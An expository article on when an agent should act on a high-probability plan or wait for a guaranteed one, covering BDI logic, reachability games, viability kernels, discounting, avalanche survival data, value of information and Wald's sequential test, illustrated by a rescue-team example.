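# Acting on a near-certain outcome or waiting for a guaranteed one

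## What makes an outcome viable, near-certain or inevitable?

An agent pursuing an outcome can often either act now on a plan that will very probably work or wait until it has a plan that cannot fail. Acting now carries a small chance of failure, while waiting causes delay and may lose the opportunity. An outcome is *viable* if some plan available to the agent now would achieve it with high probability. It is *inevitable*, or guaranteed, if it occurs in every world the agent considers possible, given the plan the agent follows. "Viability versus inevitability" is not an established name for this problem, though "viable" is a technical term in control theory and "inevitable" is one in the logic of time. The problem draws on decision theory, planning, game theory and ethics.

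Suppose a crew is stranded in bad weather. A rescue team can leave now, with a 95% chance of reaching the crew, or wait for weather in which it is certain to get through. Each hour, the crew has a 2% chance of dying.

In this case, good weather guarantees that the team will arrive, but not that anyone will still be alive when it does. Deciding to wait therefore does not make the rescue inevitable. The rescue will be guaranteed later if the crew survives until then, so the value of waiting depends on how long the wait is.

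### Worlds, choices and expected utility

A possible world is a complete way things might be, as far as the agent knows. The rescue team does not know whether its route is passable, so it must consider worlds in which the route is open and worlds in which it is blocked. The probabilities of these worlds add up to 1. If the team has a 95% chance of reaching the crew by leaving now, the worlds in which leaving now succeeds have a total probability of 0.95.

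Within each world, the future also depends on what the agent does. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, by the artificial intelligence researchers Rao and Georgeff (1991), presents a logic that represents ignorance and choice separately. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) Each world in their model is a "time tree", with one past and a branching future. The branches represent the agent's options, and the different worlds represent what the agent does not know. In the rescue case, "leave" and "wait" are branches in every world, and the worlds differ in the state of the route.

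*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) contrasts this model with an earlier one by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in which real time follows a single line and branches exist only in the agent's view of the future. "Inevitable" can therefore mean true on every course the world leaves open, or true on every course the agent can envisage. The agent's view is the one that matters for a decision, since the agent has nothing else to go on.

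Branches can also represent failed attempts. Rao and Georgeff point out that a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries leave the world in three different states. Likewise, a rescue team that has set out and crashed is in a worse position than one still at its base.

An agent learns as it acts, so a fixed list of actions is often a poor plan. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent may meet. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, written in 1991 and put online in 2013) gives the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who is sure to keep his seat if he stands for it again. He could run for the Senate instead, and he can commission an opinion poll before deciding. The numerical values, or utilities, of the outcomes are 300 for winning the Senate seat, 200 for keeping the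 House seat and 100 for losing the Senate race.

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Phil's chance of winning the Senate race is p, running is worth

300p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 200p,

which is more than the certain 200 whenever p is above one half. Maximising expected utility gives Phil a policy with a condition in it: take the poll, run for the Senate if the answer is favourable, stand for the House if it is not. Rao and Georgeff also work out the answer under *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin sends Phil to the House whatever the poll shows, because losing the Senate race is the worst thing that can happen to him, and the rule ignores how unlikely that loss may be.

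A cautious rule such as maximin does not always favour waiting for a guarantee. In the rescue case, the crew can die while the team waits, and the team can also fail if it leaves. If only the crew's survival counts, the worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin favours neither course.

### Between "optional" and "inevitable"

In Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic, the operators *optional* and *inevitable* describe the future. A statement about a path through the tree is optional at a given moment if it is true of at least one path leading on from that moment, and inevitable if it is true of all of them. A statement is therefore inevitable exactly when its negation is not optional. In Rao and Georgeff's examples, it is optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually come to an end. *Reachable* is another common word for what eventually happens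 on some path, and *Practical Reasoning*, a set of university lecture slides on multi-agent systems, pairs it with "inevitable".

These operators do not take into account how likely each path is. One path with a one-in-a-million chance is enough to make an outcome optional, and one failing path with the same chance is enough to stop it being inevitable. An outcome with a 95% chance and an outcome with a 1% chance are therefore both optional, and neither is inevitable.

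In the later paper, Rao and Georgeff give a statement a probability of at least α when the worlds in which it holds carry at least α of the total weight. An outcome is then viable if some policy makes it occur with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. For the rescue team leaving now, δ is 0.05. A viable outcome is always optional, since a plan that probably succeeds must succeed on some path. An outcome that a plan guarantees is always viable, since its probability under that plan is 1. Neither converse holds, so viability lies between the two operators. The mathematics doesn't fix how small δ has to be, but an expected-utility comparison uses the probability itself, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

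Strictly, an outcome at the top of the scale is "inevitable" only if it occurs on every branch, including branches the agent has no intention of taking. Even in perfect weather the rescue would fail this test, because the team could stay at home. The team wants a weaker guarantee from good weather, that the rescue will succeed on every path left once the team has decided to go. Rao and Georgeff's model allows for this. An agent moves from the worlds it believes possible to the worlds it intends by pruning branches, so a statement can be inevitable in the pruned tree without being inevitable in the full one. Once Phil has decided by maximin, for instance, he intends that he will inevitably stand for the House, although he could have run for the Senate.

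Such a guarantee depends on a list of possible worlds. A plan that works in every world on the list may still fail if the real world is not on it. Rao and Georgeff prove that a suitably persistent agent will inevitably come to *believe* it has achieved what it intends. To prove that it actually does so, they have to add an axiom that the agent's beliefs are true, which they concede real agents often cannot satisfy.

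### Sure, almost sure and limit-sure

An outcome can have probability 1 and still fail to occur on some paths. Suppose a plan is to toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance of no heads in n tosses is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten tosses and less than one in a million after twenty. If the tossing can go on without limit, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1. But an endless run of tails, which has probability zero, is still one of the paths in the tree because the rules allow it.

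*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) turned this difference into a scale. It studies games in which one player tries to bring play to a target state and the other tries to prevent it, with both moving at the same time. In one example, a player tries to hit an opponent with a snowball by throwing at the left or right window of a house, while the opponent chooses which window to stand behind. No fixed sequence of throws is sure to hit, because some sequence of moves by the opponent dodges every one. If the player instead picks the window by tossing a coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. The player therefore hits eventually with probability 1, although the opponent could still happen to dodge every throw.

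The scale has three grades, and viability as a fixed high probability sits below them.

| Grade | What it requires | Time to success (finite games) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | One plan reaches the target on every path | Has a fixed upper limit |
| Almost-sure | One plan reaches the target with probability 1 | May run on without limit, but the average is finite |
| Limit-sure | For any probability short of 1, some plan does at least that well | Not even the average has a limit that holds in general |
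| Viable | Some plan reaches the target with a fixed high probability, such as 0.95 | Depends on the case |

Success is limit-sure when the agent can bring its probability as close to 1 as it likes, even if no single plan achieves probability 1. In certain games with simultaneous moves, success can be limit-sure without being almost-sure, so the agent can always find a better plan but never a best one. De Alfaro and colleagues note that the two conditions coincide when a single agent faces only chance in a problem with finitely many states and actions.

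The column on time matters to anyone thinking of waiting, because a sure plan has a deadline by which it will have worked and an almost-sure plan does not. In the snowball example, a hit takes two rounds on average, but no number of rounds guarantees one.

The snowball thrower can win with probability 1 because the game repeats. If it stopped after one round, the thrower could ensure a probability of only 1/2. The rescue team's departure is a single attempt, so its probability of success stays at 0.95. If a failed attempt did no harm and the team could try again with the same odds, unlimited attempts would make success almost-sure.

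### Viability in control theory

In control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through time, viability means staying within certain limits. An aircraft must stay within its safe range of speeds, for example, and a fishery above the stock at which it collapses. Aubin and colleagues (2011), in *Viability Theory*, define the *viability kernel* as the set of starting states from which at least one course of events stays within the limits for ever. Its guaranteed counterpart is the *invariance kernel*, the set of starting states from which every course does. They make the same distinction for systems that must reach a target, such as a rescue team. The *capture basin* is the set of states from which at least one course stays within the limits until it reaches the target, and the *absorption basin* is the set from which every course does.

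Formally, this is the same contrast as the one between "optional" and "inevitable", but how much viability is worth in practice depends on what determines the course. If the agent chooses it and nothing interferes, viability amounts to a guarantee, because the agent needs only one good course. If the weather determines it, a good course is merely possible. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) treats the mixed case, in which a controller tries to keep the system within its limits and a disturbance can push it out. The *discriminating* set contains the states from which the controller can succeed against the worst disturbance. It reduces to the viable set when there is no disturbance and to the invariant set when there is no controller. Of the three, the discriminating set is closest to what the rescue team means by weather in which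 it cannot fail.

Researchers who train machines by trial and error define viability using probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure at all times with probability 1. It explains that the kernel is needed because some states are not failures themselves but lead to failure whatever the agent does, as when a car is still on the road but can no longer brake before a cliff. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the requirement to a probability of at least 1 − δ over a limited period, which is very nearly the sense of "viable" that the rescue case needs. It also requires the system to stay in regions where the machine's own model predicts the next state with little uncertainty, so a high estimate of success is not enough if the model's predictions are too uncertain.

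The chapter *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* in Aubin's book also has a parallel to the sure and almost-sure grades. It compares systems whose disturbances have no probabilities, where all courses must stay within the limits, with random systems, where almost all must.

Computing these sets is a separate difficulty. Most algorithms divide the range of possible states into a grid, and according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the kernel computed at any finite resolution may include unsafe states. Being in the computed kernel therefore may not guarantee that a state is safe, even though being in the kernel as defined does.

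### What a plan guarantees and what happens anyway

"The crew will be saved whatever happens" and "the crew will be saved if we go when the weather clears" are both claims of inevitability, but only the first makes the team's decision irrelevant. An old argument for idleness depends on confusing the two. According to this argument, there is no point in calling a doctor, because a patient who is going to recover will do so whether or not anyone calls one, and a doctor can't help a patient who isn't going to recover. The argument is right if the patient recovers in every possible future, but not if the patient recovers in every future where someone calls a doctor and in no other, because then the call guarantees the recovery.

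Logicians of action draw the distinction with two versions of an operator called "stit", short for "seeing to it that". In the basic version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Logic of Action*, an agent sees to an outcome if it holds on every course of events compatible with the agent's present choice. The *deliberative* version also requires that the outcome was not already settled. *Seeing to it that*, a set of university course notes, gives a reason for this requirement. If it is going to rain regardless, then it rains on every course compatible with my choice, so the basic version absurdly implies that I see to it that it rains. The deliberative version avoids this implication because the rain was already settled.

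Both versions require the choice to guarantee the outcome. A rescue team that leaves now and reaches the crew has not seen to the rescue in either sense, because leaving now could have failed. A logic of guarantees has no separate category for a 95% chance, which is one reason that comparing leaving now with waiting requires probabilities.

The notes also show that people can guarantee an outcome together that none of them can guarantee alone. For example, a great seminar takes place only if the professor prepares and the student studies.

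The view that nobody deliberates about what will happen anyway goes back at least to Aristotle, in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. No one deliberates about the solstices, or about whether the diagonal of a square is commensurable with its side. Nor does a Spartan deliberate about the best constitution for the Scythians, which no Spartan can bring about. Aristotle says we deliberate about things that are in our power and that go a certain way for the most part, but whose outcome is uncertain, as in medicine and navigation. This description fits a plan with a 95% chance of success fairly well. It also allows deliberation about guaranteed plans, as long as carrying them out is up to us.

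Modern writers tend to put the point in terms of freedom or intention. The philosopher Kapitan reports Richard Taylor's view that people who deliberate must believe that their eventual act is "up to" them. *Practical Reasoning* holds that it makes no sense to adopt as an intention something one believes is inevitable.

In Cohen and Levesque's model, an agent who believes that something is inevitable has to adopt it as a goal. Rao and Georgeff remove that requirement but still allow agents to intend the inevitable. Their agent can believe that the sun will rise without having sunrise as a goal, and can intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain that always comes with it. Because of the kind of logic Rao and Georgeff use, their agents even intend every logical truth, whereas deliberative stit never allows an agent to see to a logical truth.

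The rescue team can therefore deliberate about waiting even though success is certain once the weather clears. Success is certain only if the team goes, and the crew may not survive the wait.

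## When does acting now beat waiting for a guarantee?

The rescue team has to compare a 5% chance of failing now with the chance that the crew dies before the weather clears. To make this comparison, let success be worth 1 and a lost opportunity 0. Let p be the chance that acting now succeeds and f the value of a failed attempt, which is 0 if failing is no worse than losing the opportunity and negative if it does further harm. The *survival factor* s is the chance that the opportunity survives each unit of waiting, so the chance that it lasts T units is sᵀ.

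Acting now has an expected utility of p + (1 − p)f. Waiting T units for a guarantee has an expected utility of sᵀ, since success is certain if the opportunity lasts. Acting now is therefore better when

p > (sᵀ − f) / (1 − f).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the chance of success at which the two options are equally good.

The crew has a 2% chance of dying each hour, so s is 0.98. Suppose a failed attempt leaves no chance of saving the crew but doesn't harm the rescuers, so f = 0. The break-even probability is then the crew's chance of surviving the wait. That chance falls to 95% after about 2.5 hours, so the team should leave at once if the weather will take longer than that to clear. For a five-hour wait, the break-even probability is 90.4%, which is below the team's 95% chance of success.

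The answer can change if failure also kills the rescuers. Suppose four rescuers would die trying to reach a crew of two, and every life counts equally. Then f = −2, and the break-even probability for a five-hour wait rises to 96.8%. With a 95% chance of success, the team should therefore stay at base for the five hours. It should leave now only if the wait is longer than about eight hours.

| Wait for good weather | Break-even if failure harms only the crew (f = 0) | Break-even if failure also kills the rescuers (f = −2) |
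|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| 2 hours | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| 5 hours | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| 10 hours | 81.7% | 93.9% |
| 24 hours | 61.6% | 87.2% |

As the wait grows, the figures in the last column approach two thirds but never drop below it. If the chance of success were under two thirds, the attempt would lose more than it gains on average, so the team would do better not to go at all.

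These figures leave out the risk to the crew while the team is travelling. If the journey takes the same time in either weather and f = 0, that risk reduces the value of both options by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice.

### Attempts that can be repeated

Some failures leave everyone where they started. Suppose that each attempt takes an hour, succeeds 95% of the time and can be repeated after a failure. A failure then costs only an hour, which the crew has a 98% chance of surviving. If V is the chance of eventual success,

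V = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.98 × V,

which gives V = 0.95/0.951, or about 99.9%. Waiting would now be better only if the weather were going to clear within about three minutes. Even a poor plan gains a great deal from repetition. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, the chance of eventual success is about 85%, which is as good as a guarantee eight hours away.

The snowball thrower could eventually hit with probability 1 because a miss had no downside. The rescue team's probability of success is slightly below 1 because each failure uses up an hour of the crew's time.

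The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent 95% chance of success. If the 5% is instead the chance that a landslide has blocked the only road, then when the road is blocked, every attempt will fail. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery*, Chu and Halpern analyse a computer network in which both kinds of failure occur. A sender repeats a message over a link that loses each copy independently with probability γ. On average, it takes 1/(1 − γ) copies for one to get through, or about 1.05 if the link loses 5% of them. But if the receiving computer has crashed, sending more copies won't help, and a sender programmed to continue until it gets a reply will keep sending until it crashes too.

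### Survival factors and discount factors

Economists often multiply a benefit's value by a *discount factor* for each unit of time it is delayed. A benefit of 1 due in five hours has an expected value of 0.904 if it has a 98% chance of surviving each hour. The same benefit is also worth 0.904 if it is certain to arrive but is discounted by a factor of 0.98 per hour.

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* that discounting an endless series of rewards by a factor γ per step gives the same expected total as leaving the rewards undiscounted and giving the process a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. They trace this result back to 1970. The totals match because a reward at step n counts only if the process has lasted that long, which has probability γⁿ. The equivalence holds only on average, since a discounted benefit is smaller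 but certain, whereas a risky opportunity yields everything or nothing.

A discount factor of this kind therefore implies an expected lifetime. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) calculates that a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. By the same formula, s/(1 − s), the crew's 0.98 corresponds to 49 hours. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an engineering process with a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That gives an hourly factor of about 0.999998, so a delay of a few hours would barely reduce the outcome's expected value.

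A discount factor can also express a preference for having benefits sooner, regardless of risk. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) distinguish this pure time preference, which can apply even to a payoff that everyone agrees is guaranteed, from the additional discounting for the risk that a promised payoff never materialises. The distinction matters when people disagree. Medical evidence could show the rescue team that its estimate of the crew's survival is wrong, but not that the team should care less about a rescue because it happens later. Hilary Greaves's survey of discounting in public policy covers the arguments for and against a positive rate of pure time preference.

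An agent with both reasons to discount can multiply the two factors. If the team also valued a rescue 1% less for each hour of delay, the break-even probability for a five-hour wait would fall from 90.4% to 86.0%. The agent should check that its discount factor doesn't already include the risk of losing the opportunity, or it will count that risk twice.

The equivalence also holds only if the chance of losing the opportunity is the same in every period, whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant factor may be inaccurate when that chance depends on the agent's actions or on the state of the world. For instance, if the rescue team could drop blankets from the air, the crew's chance of surviving each period would depend partly on what the team did.

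### Uncertain deadlines

Many opportunities end at an unknown time, and the risk of losing them changes as time passes. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) distinguishes three common patterns: losses that grow with every moment of delay, deadlines before which delay does little or no harm, and deadlines whose timing is uncertain. For an uncertain deadline, the break-even formula still works if you replace sᵀ with the probability that the deadline falls after the wait.

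*Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options* (2026) makes the same kind of substitution for a financial contract that may disappear at a random time. It assumes that when the contract disappears is independent of the underlying asset's price. A similar assumption can easily fail in a rescue. If the storms that keep the team at base longest are also the coldest, using the crew's average survival rate will make long waits look safer than they are.

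Real risks can be far from constant, as avalanche burials show. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* (Rauch, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,643 people whose head and chest had been under the snow. Their estimated chance of survival was 91% after 10 minutes of burial, 76% after 15 and 31% after 30. The risk of dying was about 1% a minute over the first 10 minutes, but nearly 6% a minute between 15 and 30 minutes.

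With f = 0, the break-even probability is 91% for a 10-minute wait that starts at burial. It falls to about 41% for a 15-minute wait that starts 15 minutes after burial, because only 31 of every 76 people still alive at that point survive the wait. These estimates are rough (the 95% confidence interval for survival at 30 minutes is 11% to 51%), but the sharp fall is clear.

The same study found that 75% of people rescued by their companions survived, after a median burial of 10 minutes. Among those rescued by organised teams, 23% survived, after a median of 90 minutes. Delay probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the people rescued by organised teams were also buried about twice as deep.

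However, according to the review article *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients*, the first Swiss survival analysis found that survival levelled off at about 30% between 35 and 90 minutes after burial, then dropped again. How much a half-hour wait reduces the chance of survival therefore depends heavily on when the wait begins.

An agent may also be unsure how large the risk is. Suppose the crew's risk of dying is equally likely to be zero or 4% an hour. The average is still 2%, and the chance of surviving five hours is 90.8%, almost the same as at a steady 2%. The chance of surviving 50 hours is 56%, compared with 36% at a steady 2%, because the crew may be in no danger at all. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* shows that averaging over possible risks produces a curve that approximates a hyperbola. For one spread of risks, the curve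 is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is a constant. Using the average risk therefore overstates the danger of a long wait.

A less likely explanation of a situation may be the one that makes delay harmful. Horvitz and Seiver describe an unconscious motorcyclist whose most probable injury is severe, permanent brain damage, which fast treatment would do little to help. There is also a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, in which case immediate transport would help. They measure urgency by the *expected cost of delayed action*, the difference in expected utility between taking the best action now and taking the best action later. Even an improbable injury can account for most of this cost.

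Paramedics may have to choose between treating a patient at the scene and leaving for hospital immediately. Treatment at the scene delays the journey but can slow the patient's decline. It helps if it extends the time the patient has to reach hospital by more than the delay.

### A guarantee that may never arrive

So far the team has known when the weather will clear. Suppose instead that in each hour the weather has a chance g of clearing, if it hasn't cleared already. With f = 0, the value of waiting, W, is then

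W = sg / (1 − s(1 − g)).

If g is 20%, the weather takes five hours to clear on average, and W is 90.7%. This is slightly better than a fixed five-hour wait, because clearing early raises the crew's chance of success more than clearing late by the same amount lowers it. Waiting beats a 95% chance now only if g is above about 39%.

In this example, a team that decides to wait has no reason to change its mind later, because after an hour without good weather it faces the same choice. The team only needs to compare leaving now with waiting until the weather clears, since waiting for a while and then leaving anyway is never better than both.

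A few papers on whether to walk or wait for a bus consider the same options. *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting* (Morton, 2008) compares waiting indefinitely, walking immediately, and waiting for a set time before walking. If the choice is between the first two, a traveller who wants to minimise the expected journey time should wait when the expected wait is no longer than the time the bus would save. If walking takes 24 minutes and the bus takes 6, that limit is 18 minutes. Here the guaranteed option, walking, is the one available now. *Walk versus Wait* (2008), the analysis Morton builds on, also finds no point in walking to the next stop to wait there, since the traveller could have caught the same bus at the first one.

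Waiting is different when the bus may have been cancelled, because each minute without a bus makes cancellation more likely. In an example from Chu and Halpern, Alice has been waiting 20 minutes for Bob. If Bob is usually punctual, he probably isn't coming, but if he is often half an hour late, he may well be on his way. How long Alice should wait depends on these probabilities, how much the meeting matters and how much she loses with each minute she waits. Waiting is valuable partly because she learns more about whether Bob is coming.

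If waiting means losing the chance to make the attempt, its value can't be higher than the probability that the guarantee ever arrives. With f = 0, a 95% attempt is then better whenever the chance that the weather never clears in time is more than 5%, however short the wait might otherwise be. But if the attempt would still be available later, a short wait may be the best plan. Suppose the weather has a 90% chance of clearing within the hour and otherwise never clears. Waiting an hour and then leaving in any case gives a success rate of 0.98 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95), or 97.5%.

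It can be reasonable to start waiting and later give up, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), imagine a blackbird choosing between a raspberry bush and a blackberry bush. The blackberries are more nourishing but will probably ripen later, and crows may eat the fruit first. Both crops might also ripen early. As time passes without an early crop, the expected value of the blackberries falls more than that of the raspberries, because early blackberries would have been worth more. The bird may therefore do best to wait for the blackberries at first and then switch to the raspberries.

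An agent that insists on a guarantee may even have to keep trying or waiting for ever. This can happen in Chu and Halpern's network if each computer might crash but might also run for ever. A sender that never gives up will send messages for ever if the receiver has crashed, while a sender that gives up may leave a running receiver waiting for ever. Every method of sending and receiving therefore has some chance of endless sending or waiting, unless the computers have another way to tell whether the other is still running.

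### What a guarantee is worth

In an expected-utility calculation, a guarantee is a probability of 1, and the break-even formula adds no extra value for certainty. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 100% is therefore worth as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. Many people value the increase to 100% more, and whether they are right to is a separate question.

Chu and Halpern criticise engineers for treating desirable properties as all or nothing. They compare a system that is never unsafe but stalls 20% of the time with one that is unsafe 2% of the time and stalls 2% of the time. Which is better depends on how bad stalling is compared with being unsafe, but an engineer who requires guaranteed safety will reject the second system without making that comparison. Likewise, a rescue team that refuses to leave without a guarantee avoids failed attempts, but may lose more crews by waiting.

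If 100 teams faced five-hour waits with f = 0, about 5 crews would die if the teams left at once and about 10 if they waited. A common objection is that such averages matter only for choices made many times, and this team faces the choice only once. Joe Carlsmith answers this objection in *On expected utility, part 2* with a more extreme choice, between saving one person for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who takes the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

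Suppose the 1,000 people live if ball 1 is drawn from an urn of 100 balls. Every ball is equally likely, so it makes no difference whether a given person is saved by ball 1 or ball 2. One can reassign people one at a time until each ball saves ten of them. The gamble then saves ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one. The argument doesn't involve repeating the choice, but it does assume that each life has the same value however many others are saved. Carlsmith acknowledges that this assumption makes the case an easy one.

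In the rescue case, f = −2 came from a simple count of lives, but many choices involve values that are harder to compare. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to take a walk, but deer may eat their garden while they are gone. If the garden is worth ten walks, walking is better only when the chance of deer is below 10%. A person who refuses to estimate that chance still has to go or stay, and if they want their choices to be consistent with expected utility, either choice implies something about the probabilities and values. A rescue team that accepts the 95% figure but still waits five hours is acting as if f were below about −0.92. This means treating the additional harm of a failed attempt as almost as bad as losing the crew, and the team can ask whether it believes that.

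The probabilities may be unreliable too. Chu and Halpern compare an option that guarantees a utility of 100 with one that has an expected utility of 101 but a real chance of yielding 0. They say there is a good case for the second if the numbers are sound and the choice recurs often, but the guarantee may be preferable if the numbers are suspect. However, they expect small errors to do little harm, because these usually change the decision only when the options are almost equally good. If the rescue team's true chance of success were 89% rather than 95%, leaving now would be the wrong choice for a five-hour wait with f = 0, but it would reduce the chance of a rescue by only 1.4 percentage points. This reasoning does not apply to estimates that are badly wrong.

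### Right decisions that fail

If the team leaves with a 95% chance of success, it will fail one time in twenty even if leaving was the right decision. People find this hard to keep in mind when they judge others. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision makers, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good.

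One of the original experiments had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 and showed each person only one outcome, so no one could compare a success with a failure. Participants again rated the same decision better when it succeeded.

Outside such experiments, a bad outcome can be evidence that the estimate behind a decision was wrong. A rescue is twice as likely to fail if its true chance of success is 90% rather than 95%. But one failure is weak evidence, and a reviewer would learn more by comparing many of the team's estimates with what happened. A sound decision also doesn't make the loss any smaller. Carlsmith stresses that accepting a risk is no reason to stop trying to reduce it, so a team that is right to leave with a 95% chance of success should still look for a safer route on the way.

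## How much checking is worth the delay?

The rescue team can also check the route before it decides whether to leave now or wait for a guarantee. Suppose the 5% risk in leaving now is that a landslide has blocked the road, and that in five hours the team could fly instead. As before, waiting five hours gives a 90.4% chance of success, and a failed attempt harms only the crew.

If the team could instantly learn whether the road was open, it would drive if it was and otherwise wait to fly. Its chance of success would be 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.904, or 99.5%. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. Here it is about 4.5 percentage points.

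A check that takes an hour is worth less, because the crew may die in the meantime. The chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.904, or 97.6%, which is still better than leaving at once. The check is worth making if it takes less than about 2.4 hours.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose a passing driver's reports about the road are right 60% of the time. If the driver says the road is blocked, the chance that it is open falls only from 95% to 93%. Driving is still better than waiting, so the report is worthless even if it takes no time. If such reports were right 90% of the time, hearing that the road was blocked would lower the chance to 68%, and the team should wait. Getting a report this reliable without delay would raise the overall chance of a rescue to 98.2%.

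### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true, and let k stand for a possible result of an observation. The contribution of act j to expected utility from the cases in which the result is k is

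f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

An agent who looks first can choose the best act for each result, so its expected utility is Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). An agent who doesn't look has to choose one act for all results, so its expected utility is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). Looking first can't give a lower expected utility, because the informed agent could choose the same act every time. The two are equal only if a single act is at least as good as any other whatever the result.

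Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given a similar answer in 1931 using repeated bets, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note.

The theorem holds only on average, so a free observation can still mislead. A false report of a landslide may keep the team at base while the crew dies. The proof assumes that the agent revises its probabilities in the standard way, and that looking doesn't change how well any act would work. The second assumption fails if a scout sets off a landslide while inspecting the road. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz denies that the theorem always holds and examines the assumptions behind its proof.

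For an agent deciding whether to act now, the most important condition is that getting the information takes no time or other resources. When checking takes time, the agent has to decide when to stop.

### Wald's sequential test

Evidence often arrives a little at a time, and the agent can stop after any piece. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced a problem like this as analysts at Columbia University during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how their problem led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis.

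An agent can use Wald's test to choose between two hypotheses. After each observation, the agent calculates how many times more probable the evidence so far is under the first hypothesis than under the second. If this ratio rises above an upper limit, the agent accepts the first hypothesis, and if it falls below a lower limit, the agent accepts the second. Otherwise, the agent makes another observation.

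For example, suppose a road sensor gives independent readings of "open" or "blocked", each of which is right 80% of the time. Each "open" reading multiplies the odds that the road is open by four, and each "blocked" reading divides them by four. If the road is equally likely to be open or blocked at the start, a lead of three "open" readings raises the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. Three readings are enough if they agree, but mixed readings take longer.

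Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average of all tests with the same error rates. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculate how much time it saves over a test whose length is fixed in advance. They consider a signal that drifts either up or down beneath random noise. Their formulas give these times, in the units of their model:

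| Allowed chance of error | Length of a fixed test | Average length of Wald's test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 41% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 0.88 | 46% |
| 5% | 2.71 | 1.32 | 51% |
| 1% | 5.41 | 2.25 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 9.55 | 3.45 | 64% |

When the allowed error is the same for both hypotheses, the saving is between 36% and 75%. It approaches 75% very slowly as the allowed error shrinks. To save 74%, the agent would have to set the allowed error at about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

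Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% takes about 1.4 more units of time on average, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about another 1.2. The second cut takes almost as long as the first but prevents only a tenth as many mistakes. No finite amount of time would bring the error rate down to zero.

### The best place to stop

A short calculation gives the approximate stopping point. Let L be the cost of a mistake, c the cost of each unit of time, and e^(−It) the chance of error after time t, where I measures how informative the evidence is. The total expected cost is

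L e^(−It) + ct.

At time t, further checking reduces the expected cost of mistakes at the rate LI e^(−It) and adds delay costs at the rate c. The agent should continue while the first rate is higher, and stop when they are equal. The remaining chance of error is then

e^(−It) = c / (LI),

and the time spent checking is ln(LI/c) / I. If a mistake costs 1,000, each period costs 1 and I is 0.5, the agent should stop with a 0.2% chance of error, after 12.4 periods. Stopping much earlier or later costs more:

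| Confidence on stopping | Periods spent checking | Expected cost of a mistake | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.0 | 50 | 56.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 10 | 19.2 |
| 99.8% | 12.4 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 99.99% | 18.4 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| 99.9999% | 27.6 | 0.001 | 27.6 |

Higher stakes justify only moderately more checking. If the loss from a mistake were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the agent should accept only a thousandth of the chance of error, which would take another 13.8 periods of checking.

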